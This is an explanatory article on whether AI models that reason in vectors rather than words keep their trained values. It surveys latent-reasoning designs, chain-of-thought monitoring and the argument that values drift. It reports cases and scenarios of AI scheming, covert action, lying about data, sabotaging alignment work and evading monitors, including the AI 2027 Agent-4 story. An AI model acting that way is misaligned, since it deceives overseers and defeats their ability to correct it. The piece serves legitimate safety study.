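# Whether AI models that reason outside natural language stay aligned with human values

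## How language models are given values, and how they can reason without words

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these networks further to turn them into assistants, and part of that training aims to give them values like honesty, helpfulness and a refusal to take part in serious harm. Researchers call a model aligned when it acts on the values and intentions its developers and users want it to have, including in situations its training did not cover.

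In nearly all of this training, the model reads text, writes text and is scored on text. Models have also done most of their longer reasoning in text, writing out the steps of a hard problem before answering. Some newer designs carry out part of the reasoning in vectors (lists of numbers) that are never turned into words. Researchers disagree about whether values learned through text still govern this kind of reasoning. Much of the disagreement depends on what each stage of training scores and where in the computation the reasoning happens.

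### From text to vectors and back

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector that stands for it, called an embedding, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the vector at each position in the text, drawing on that position and the ones before it. One trip up the stack is a forward pass, and the vector that leaves the top layer is the hidden state. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, h_t is the hidden state at position t, and the probabilities for the next token are

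softmax(W h_t)

Here the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

Picking a single token discards a lot of information. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use, chooses among some 50,000 tokens, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. Anything else in the hidden state, such as how close the runner-up was, does not go back into the bottom of the stack. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on the safety of wordless reasoning, puts the loss at almost all of the information in the last layer. A new pass does have more than the tokens to work with, because a layer can also look up vectors that lower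 layers computed at earlier positions. But those lookups only carry information upward, so in an ordinary model only the chosen token travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

In a single pass, a language model can perform only as many consecutive steps of computation as it has layers. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can continue from there. The text a model writes in this way before its answer is its chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to this written reasoning. The length of task that models can complete without it has also been growing, at roughly half the pace.

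### Where values enter, and what training scores

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model takes in a passage of human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty includes no measure of right and wrong, so a cruel sentence counts as much as a kind one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls this objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

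Language models pick up values from their training text as they learn how people and characters behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. They then had each model, in the role of an AI assistant, choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of written scenarios. The model trained on the ordinary mix of text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. When about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure, the figure fell to 9%, and much of the improvement remained after later training. Because the model only chooses between two written options, the test measures what sort of assistant the model predicts it will be more directly than what it would do with real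 tools.

Developers next train the model on example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote the responses they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The model is scored as in pretraining, on the probability it gives each next token, but people have now selected the text as an example of good behavior.

Ratings apply to an answer as a whole. Human graders are inconsistent when they hand out absolute marks, so, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers show them two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If raters preferred answer y to answer y′ for prompt x, the usual training loss for the reward model r is

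−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other: the loss is about 0.13. If it has them two points the wrong way round, the loss is about 2.13, and training corrects it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then has the main model write fresh answers and shifts it toward those that the reward model scores highly. The effect was large. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues were careful about what they had achieved, though. Their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of one group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and they did not equate those preferences with human values in any broader sense.

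An AI system guided by written principles can do the rating instead of people. The principles then shape only the labels, and the trained model never sees them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train on the written specification directly. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. OpenAI filters out poor results, deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. This step scores every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that is given the policies. In OpenAI's example, its o1 model decodes a request that a user has disguised in a simple cipher, notes in its chain of thought that the disguise is a trick, works through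 the policy and refuses. The method requires a written chain of thought to train on.

Anthropic uses its specification in more of the training process. It published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Claude uses the text to generate training material, including documents that explain the constitution, conversations where it applies, responses that fit it and rankings of possible responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of some of this kind of material. They fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passes up an unethical shortcut, and misbehavior in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. That reasoning was addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the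 model's extended thinking in all of these transcripts, so the gain came from training on visible prose.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a model skills more than values. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the training rewards a correct final result. This matters here because the training does not score the intermediate steps, whether the model writes them in English or represents them as vectors.

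### Three ways to reason without words

Every language model does some reasoning without words. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Danube rises can answer "Berlin" without writing "Germany". Hao and colleagues cite earlier experiments on two-step questions like this one, in which researchers recovered the unwritten middle term from vectors inside the network. This reasoning happens within one forward pass, so the number of layers limits how far it can go. Today's aligned models all rely on this wordless computation, and the newer designs differ in how long it continues.

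One way to lengthen it is to feed the hidden state back in. Hao and colleagues, working at Meta, called their design Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. There the model computes its hidden state as usual but picks no token. The vector itself goes back in at the bottom of the stack, in the place where the next token's embedding would have gone, and the pass after that produces another vector. With x for the question and z for each continuous thought, the sequence runs

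x → z₁ → z₂ → … → z_L → answer

The number of thoughts, L, is usually fixed in advance, often at six, and a second marker switches the model back to writing text. To train the model, Hao and colleagues started with worked solutions in words and replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. They scored only the remaining text.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept this loop and added a small network that adjusts each hidden state before it goes back in. Unlike the earlier design, it trains one model on both a written and a wordless version of the same solution, and makes their hidden states more similar at a single token just before the answer. Built on GPT-2, CODI scored within half a percentage point of written reasoning on grade-school mathematics and was the first design of its type to match it.

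The other way is to run the same layers several times before picking a token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and a model built on it a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers in three groups. Two layers, the prelude P, turn the input into vectors e. Four layers form the recurrent block R, which runs r times over. Two more, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

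e = P(x)
s₀ = random numbers
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

At 32 loops, the eight layers perform the computation of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block receives e again on each loop, which keeps the process stable and helps it settle on a result that does not depend on the random starting state. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training, so the model can run with few or many loops and can stop once another loop barely changes the state.

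*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea at a larger scale of training with Ouro, two models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro loops its whole stack up to four times, and after each loop a learned gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the chance of having stopped by then is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the model stops after the second loop and picks its token. Huginn's training scores the prediction made after the last loop, whereas Ouro's pretraining scores the prediction from every loop against the human text, weighted by the probability of stopping there. Ouro's intermediate states are therefore trained directly to predict words, unlike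 Coconut's continuous thoughts.

Coconut and CODI replace the written chain of thought with a gap in the transcript, marked at each end. Looping lengthens the computation between tokens but leaves the transcript intact, because the model still picks a token after each set of loops and can still write out its reasoning. Written reasoning has also remained useful in looped models so far. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn, a looped model, on grade-school mathematics and found it far more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when the researchers suppressed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also seems to be a looped model. *What is neuralese?* summarizes press reports that it reuses some of its layers and still depends on a written chain of thought.

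Looping can also hide a lot of computation, which makes the contrast with continuous thoughts less clear. With six continuous thoughts, the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, makes seven passes, or 84 layers of computation in a row, between the question and the answer. Huginn at 32 loops runs through 132 layers before each token. But an overseer of Huginn gets a readable token after each stretch, and over a long chain of thought those tokens form a record that Coconut does not leave.

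### How much a vector can carry

People who favor latent reasoning and people who fear it both cite its bandwidth. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and usually less, because some tokens are much more likely than others. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. The model Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits. Its hidden state has 5,280 numbers at each position, and at 16 bits each, every number could in principle hold as much information as a whole token.

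The nominal figure is an upper limit, and a model may use far less. Many changes to the last few digits have no effect on what the network does next, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use the remaining capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) looked for the practical limit by optimizing input vectors until a language model could reproduce a given text from them. The best result was 1,568 tokens from a single vector. The small model Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Models can therefore read this much information from vectors, but the researchers had to search for the vectors separately for each text, which is far from a model learning to write them for its own use. Trained systems currently achieve modest compression. CODI's six thoughts and two markers replace written solutions about three times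 as long, or about eight times as long when the solutions are wordy.

The comparison also covers only a single step. A thousand-token chain of thought can hold up to 16,600 bits, and anyone can inspect all of it afterward.

### Reading, encoding and values

The popular name for reasoning in vectors, "neuralese", is older than any of these models. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, coined it for the messages that cooperating agents learn to send each other. In one of their games, two simulated cars that can't see each other exchange vectors to avoid colliding at an intersection. The code emerged in training because it worked, and it looked nothing like English. The researchers translated each vector into the human phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Writers on AI safety now use the word mostly for vectors that a single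 model passes to itself.

Discussions of neuralese tend to conflate three questions: whether an overseer can read the reasoning, whether the model's way of encoding it has moved away from human words and concepts (representational drift), and whether the goals of the reasoning have changed (value drift). Most combinations of answers are possible. The two cars, for example, used a code that no human could read directly and that had never resembled human language, yet they earned a shared reward and their aims did not conflict.

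Reasoning can also be missing from the transcript but still be encoded in a form close to words. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied the matrix W to Coconut's continuous thoughts, as if the model were about to pick a token. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The model wrote only the answer, 70, but the top-ranked tokens for its successive thoughts included 30, then 40, then 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected steps in most of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. Sums in a small model are a favorable case because the intermediate results are single tokens, whereas a judgment about whether to deceive someone has no obvious token to look for.

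Conversely, a model's values can shift while everything it writes stays readable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before. In a related experiment, a model reasoned in ordinary English that an overseer could read. It often worked through ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then took the more profitable option anyway.

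Reading a model's reasoning is a large part of how developers currently check for alignment, but a model with readable reasoning can still be misaligned. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a written specification against scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI said that these results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the field is unprepared for models that reason opaquely and can tell when someone is testing them.

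## The case that values drift once reasoning leaves language

OpenAI's warning about opaque reasoning is about what overseers would lose. A bolder claim is that the model's values would change as well, because a model that learned its values from language might stop applying them once it reasons in something else. Several writers have defended parts of this claim, though most of them commit to only one or two of its steps. In full, the argument runs:

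1. A model's grasp of human values comes from human text.
2. Written reasoning stays close to that text, because each step is a likely continuation of it.
3. Latent steps have no such tie, and outcome-based training keeps whatever encoding produces right answers.
4. So the encoding drifts away from human words and concepts.
5. A drifted encoding may carry different aims, and nobody would see the change.

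The first four steps are empirical claims that researchers could test on a trained network, and there is already evidence on the first two. The last step relies on an inference that a change in encoding means a change in aims, which the earlier steps do not establish. It also includes the empirical claim that overseers would miss the change.

### Text as the source of a model's values

The most direct evidence that values come from text is an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which training on documents about well-behaved AI systems made a model choose misaligned actions far less often. They trained four models on roughly 550 billion tokens each. The first model's data was an ordinary mix of web text. For the second, they replaced discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, with other text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents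 to the ordinary mix, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions, working from published writing on AI safety. One question draws on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In that question, the model being tested has to design its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the main questions, but the researchers wrote none for a second, held-out set.

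| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering improved the model's choices, so ordinary web text had been making them worse. The documents about badly behaved AI did modest harm, and only in the situations they covered, but the benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI carried over to the held-out questions. Adding the latter only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit.

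All four models then went through the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of ranked answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time on the main questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so imitation alone does not explain how text shapes a model's values. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behavior more easily when the model has already seen plenty of it.

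These effects are large enough to make the first step of the argument hard to dispute. But the argument holds only if the model's values also depend on words while it reasons, and an experiment that varies only the training text cannot show that they do.

### How closely written reasoning follows human text

When a model writes out its reasoning, the probability of a chain of n tokens after a question x is

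p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Pretraining fitted each of these factors to human writing. A line of thought that no person would write therefore starts out very improbable, and the improbability multiplies with each token.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, in practice, pretraining leaves models using written reasoning much as people use language, a tendency they call a natural-language prior. Their position paper has about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They accept that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings that nobody could decode. But they also point out that on a task that needs enough consecutive steps, an ordinary transformer (the standard design of language model) has to use its chain of thought as working memory. So for hard tasks, some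 of the real reasoning must appear in the text, and by default people can understand it.

That default depends on how developers train the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that, before reasoning models, nearly all the training pressure came from text that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes much of this human influence because it changes the written steps only through their effect on the final answer. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that language models could drift away from legible English under outcome-based rewards.

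Commercial models show signs of this. Some AI researchers told The Information that chains of thought deteriorate into gibberish more often as companies train larger reasoning models, and one OpenAI researcher expected the leading models' reasoning to become illegible within about a year. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* discusses a chain of thought that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data in barely coherent English. A year later, though, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reading chains of thought was still critical for studying the company's newest models. He gives several reasons why it is becoming less reliable, but illegible English is not among them.

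Written reasoning is therefore tied to human text, but only loosely. This weakens the drift argument, which assumes a stronger tie. But the same evidence also supports the argument, because it shows that outcome-based training can change how a model encodes its reasoning even when the model has to use ordinary words.

### What training leaves open when the steps are vectors

Continuous thoughts like Coconut's give training even less to hold on to. Once they have replaced all the written steps, the loss is

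−log p(answer | x, z₁, …, z_L)

and it contains no term for what the thoughts z should look like. Suppose a network began to scramble each thought with some reversible function g, and the layers that read the thoughts learned to undo it. Every answer would keep the same probability, so the loss would be the same too. Training on answers alone gives the network no reason to prefer a human-like encoding over a scrambled one. If a stranger encoding is slightly more efficient, training will favor it. A written chain has no such freedom at the outset, because a model that swapped the meanings of "true" and "false" would be writing sentences that pretraining had made improbable.

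Existing designs tie latent reasoning more closely to human text than this argument assumes. Coconut learned its continuous thoughts from written solutions, and when Hao and colleagues trained it without those solutions, it did no better than a model with no chain of thought. The looped model Ouro is trained to predict human text after every loop. The argument therefore applies best to a future model that learns long stretches of latent reasoning from outcomes alone.

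*AI 2027* describes roughly this kind of model. A fictional company called OpenBrain gives its model Agent-3 "neuralese recurrence" in March 2027, along with a long-term memory stored in vectors. By September, the neuralese of its successor, Agent-4, is as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a forecast and cite no experiment in which such a language emerged.

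Companies might adopt neuralese even though it slows pretraining. An ordinary model can learn from every word of a known sentence at once, because all the inputs are already available, but a model that reasons in neuralese has to wait at each position for the vector from the one before. *AI 2027* predicts that this will matter less as companies spend a larger share of their computing power on later training. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* similarly predicts that companies may turn to architectures with hidden reasoning if reinforcement learning grows enough to use up the savings from parallel training. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reported no known use of neuralese in leading companies' frontier models, but in September 2026 Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* described recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra.

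Redwood Research is more cautious about predicting drift. Its researchers measured how much models can do without any chain of thought. According to MATS, a research fellowship program, GPT-5.5's limit is tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. The researchers write that models that reason extensively in this way "might also drift further from human patterns of thought", because text from pretraining no longer constrains them. They add that such models would be harder to understand and might be more likely to scheme. The researchers measured ability, so the drift and the scheming are conjectures about what greater ability would bring.

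### The claim that alignment training loses its grip

*Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest claim. It argues that a model with a private latent code would stop representing things in the part of its vector space where human concepts lie. Human feedback is about concepts such as honesty or harm. If the model no longer reasons with those concepts, an update meant to discourage deception would change structures other than the ones that produce it. The post concludes that this would break the only known way of keeping a model corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction.

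This is the one version of the argument in which drift in the encoding directly defeats alignment training. The post supports it mainly with analogies. Human dialects diverge fastest when social ties weaken, and small differences in communication can grow until a population splits into groups with separate norms. By analogy, several models that shared a private code might develop their own conventions and cooperate more easily with each other than with people. These analogies have some force for a population of communicating models, but much less for a single model passing vectors to itself, which is the case the title is about.

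The post also cites work by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning" as evidence that models can hide messages in vectors. But in those experiments, one model passed traits to another through written training data, such as lists of numbers, which shows that text can carry hidden signals too. Gradients do pass back through continuous thoughts during training, so the post would need to show that the resulting updates change the wrong things, and it reports no experiment on this.

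The case starts from a remark by Pachocki, who is described as working on "private latent reasoning" at OpenAI. The source cited is a third party's YouTube video from November 1, 2025, "OpenAI is deploying the forbidden method". The remark most likely comes from an OpenAI livestream, which *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety* dates to October 28. The transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), shows that Pachocki was talking about written chains of thought. OpenAI keeps parts of a model's reasoning "free from supervision", meaning that training does not reward the model for having good thoughts. If it did, the model might learn to write what its trainers want to read. ChatGPT shows users a summary because OpenAI would find it hard to leave a fully visible chain of thought unsupervised for long. Pachocki called this "controlled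 privacy" and presented it as a way of keeping the model's reasoning open to study.

So the reasoning was in words, and "private" meant shielded from the training signal. The LessWrong post wrongly describes a policy for preserving informative text as a plan to replace that text with vectors. Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which lists latent reasoning among the threats to monitoring. The post's argument doesn't depend on the attribution, because it would apply to any company that built such a model, but the post is not evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2025.

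### From a changed encoding to changed aims

Scrambled thoughts make drift plausible, but a change in encoding does not by itself change a network's aims. If a network scrambles its vectors and reads them back correctly, it gives the same answers as before, including to moral questions, even though its encoding has changed completely.

In *AI 2027*, the reward causes the drift. Agent-3 and Agent-4 have the same pretraining and both reason in neuralese, but only Agent-4 schemes against the company. The difference is that Agent-4 has had much more training on difficult tasks. That training mostly rewards success, and outside a narrow range of checkable cases, it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest.

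The scenario describes several ways this weakens the values from earlier training, all of which could also happen to a model that reasons in English. The model's concept of honesty may shift until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. The model may come to put helpfulness ahead of honesty and lie to complete a task. Or it may start to gather resources in order to be helpful and, after enough reward, pursue them for their own sake.

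Pachocki describes much the same process in *An Alien Mind*. A model may start with thoughts that seem aligned, but enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend those thoughts to fit the goal. Pachocki believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

Defenders of the drift argument can reply that language slows this process. A model learns from human writing which words tend to follow "honest." If it starts to use the word more loosely in a written chain of reasoning, its own next-word predictions will tend to pull the reasoning back toward the ordinary meaning, and an overseer can also catch the misuse. A vector that stands for honesty only has to help the model reach the answer. If a looser notion of honesty earns more reward, outcome-based training can gradually stretch the concept with nothing to pull it back.

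This is probably the best available argument that drift in a model's encodings could lead to drift in its aims. It makes the final step a testable claim about how firmly human usage fixes a model's concepts. Neither *AI 2027* nor the LessWrong post measures that, and Pachocki's account suggests that the influence of human usage may be weak, since a model can keep thoughts that seem aligned and still use them to serve another goal. Until someone measures it, the more defensible claim is that the reward drives value drift and latent reasoning removes something that might have slowed it.

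### Whether anyone would notice

The claim that overseers would miss the change has broader support. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning in text: it may need to write to finish the task, or it may tend to write even when it doesn't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same subject, cites research by Google DeepMind and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. This research suggests that written reasoning becomes more faithful as tasks get harder. Latent reasoning removes the need to write, and the tendency alone is much weaker protection because a model that knows it is being watched may suppress it. Korbak and colleagues do not predict that a latent reasoner's values would drift, but they want developers to weigh the loss of monitoring before adopting such an architecture, and to record the decision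 in the safety documentation if they deploy the model.

*What is neuralese?* also objects to the loss of monitoring rather than to drift. It compares the choice between language and neuralese to hiring for a high-stakes job, where an employer could interview candidates and listen to their reasoning, or rely on a research team that may one day decode intentions from brain scans. Interviews are imperfect, but nobody would give them up before the scans worked.

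If a chain of thought leaves out information, a better monitor cannot recover it from the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates this failure from two others: the information is present but illegible, or it is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. The paper treats missing information as the most serious of the three, because a chain of thought that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help a monitor. It also found that developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, but it leaves open how well the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion.

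Monitoring is becoming less reliable even for models that write out their reasoning. Pachocki gives three causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing anything down. A fair comparison would therefore be between latent reasoning and current written reasoning, with these weaknesses.

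People might still notice the drift, however. Even in *AI 2027*, the company catches Agent-4 without being able to read its neuralese. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been sabotaging them. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states, keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, and the rest of the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but the company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

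## The case that alignment carries over to reasoning without words

There are three replies to the drift argument, which assumes that wordless reasoning is a new setting for a model's values. The first is that those values already operate without words, because every language model computes in vectors and turns the result into text only at the end. The second is that latent reasoners start out as models of human text and keep the concepts they learned from it. The third comes from Joe Carlsmith, who argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a model could be safe even if its motives were strange by human standards. The replies are independent, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

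### Values in the weights

Training changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, so any values it instills must be stored there. Those values take effect through the hidden states that the weights produce. For example, refusal corresponds largely to a single direction in the hidden states of many chat models. On this view, text makes a model's values visible, and the model would still have them if it stopped writing for a while.

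In a 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku carries out one trained habit, declining to answer questions about people it doesn't know. They broke the network's activity into features, patterns that each respond to one recognizable thing, and mapped how the features affect each other. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers instead gave it a sentence about Batkin to complete, outside the chat format, it guessed pickleball. In the chat format, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for people the model knows about, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

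Admitting ignorance is a small part of honesty, and here the model selects that response before it starts its reply. This account of the mechanism is incomplete, though. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan.

The same article describes a model giving an incorrect explanation of its own computation. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two processes in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines that its last digit is 5. When asked how it got 95, the model gave the standard explanation of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This fits the view that words are an output of the reasoning, but it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's account of itself.

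### How much models do without writing

Redwood Research tested how much 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), can do without a chain of thought. The 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. The prompts and output formats kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

They measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, for others they ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The second was the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which OpenAI's o3-mini solved the question in eight attempts. For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

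P(success) = σ(a − b log t)

where t is the human time, a and b are fitted numbers, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. The model's time horizon is the t at which it succeeds half the time, which is where a = b log t. They did the same with tokens in place of time.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
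| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The projections are much less certain than the trend. In an online discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that only one task in the main set takes people more than half an hour, and that many of the tasks that most influence the result have no measured human times. Using only measured times barely changes the doubling time, which becomes 349 days, but the interval then runs from 166 to 1,883 days. Redwood Research's team replied that leaving out any single benchmark did not materially change the conclusions, and that adding longer tasks had little effect on the trend.

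The researchers think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough to work out a long-term plan for gaining power. This supports the carry-over argument because many of the choices that reveal a model's values are short, and today's models can make them without writing anything down. But the study measured ability and did not compare how well models behave with and without a chain of thought.

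### Why the amount matters

A model that behaves well when it reasons for three minutes without writing anything down might not behave well when it does so for three days. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this difference precise with a measure borrowed from complexity theory. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run between two points that a person can read.

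The calculation breaks the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and counts operations that can run at the same time as one step. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because many pairs can be added at once. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output takes nine steps. The first hidden layer takes two, one to multiply and one to apply its activation function. The second takes four, because it also has to sum four numbers, which adds two steps. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to sum. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

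A network's depth limits what it can compute in a single forward pass. Under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that a shallow circuit of practical size cannot, including one general form of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one pass. This supports the point by Korbak and colleagues that hard tasks force some of the reasoning into text, but continuous thoughts remove the depth limit.

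Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar definition and give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width of the hidden states raises it only to 5,400. A thousand continuous thoughts in a row would raise it to more than five million. Looping has a smaller effect because it multiplies depth by the number of loops, but the researchers estimate that even a doubling equals years of growth in ordinary models. Among open-weight models that write out their chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

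These figures depend heavily on which steps count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines its text over up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can read what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if somebody can. In practice it uses 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts the first figure to about a third. Coconut's opaque depth also depends on what counts as readable, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode its continuous thoughts.

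Values can operate without words, as they do in every forward pass, so that part of the first argument survives the objection. But in today's reasoning models, each pass ends in a token whose meaning comes from human text, and a long chain of thought contains thousands of these tokens. The models' good behavior is therefore evidence about reasoning that mixes vectors and words. A slight distortion that does no harm in one pass could build up over a thousand passes with no words in between, and the behavior of current models cannot rule that out.

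### Concepts and character learned from text

The second argument starts from how developers build latent reasoners. Shen and colleagues made CODI from GPT-2, and Ouro learned to predict human text after each of its loops. Models like these learn human concepts before anyone trains them to reason at length in vectors.

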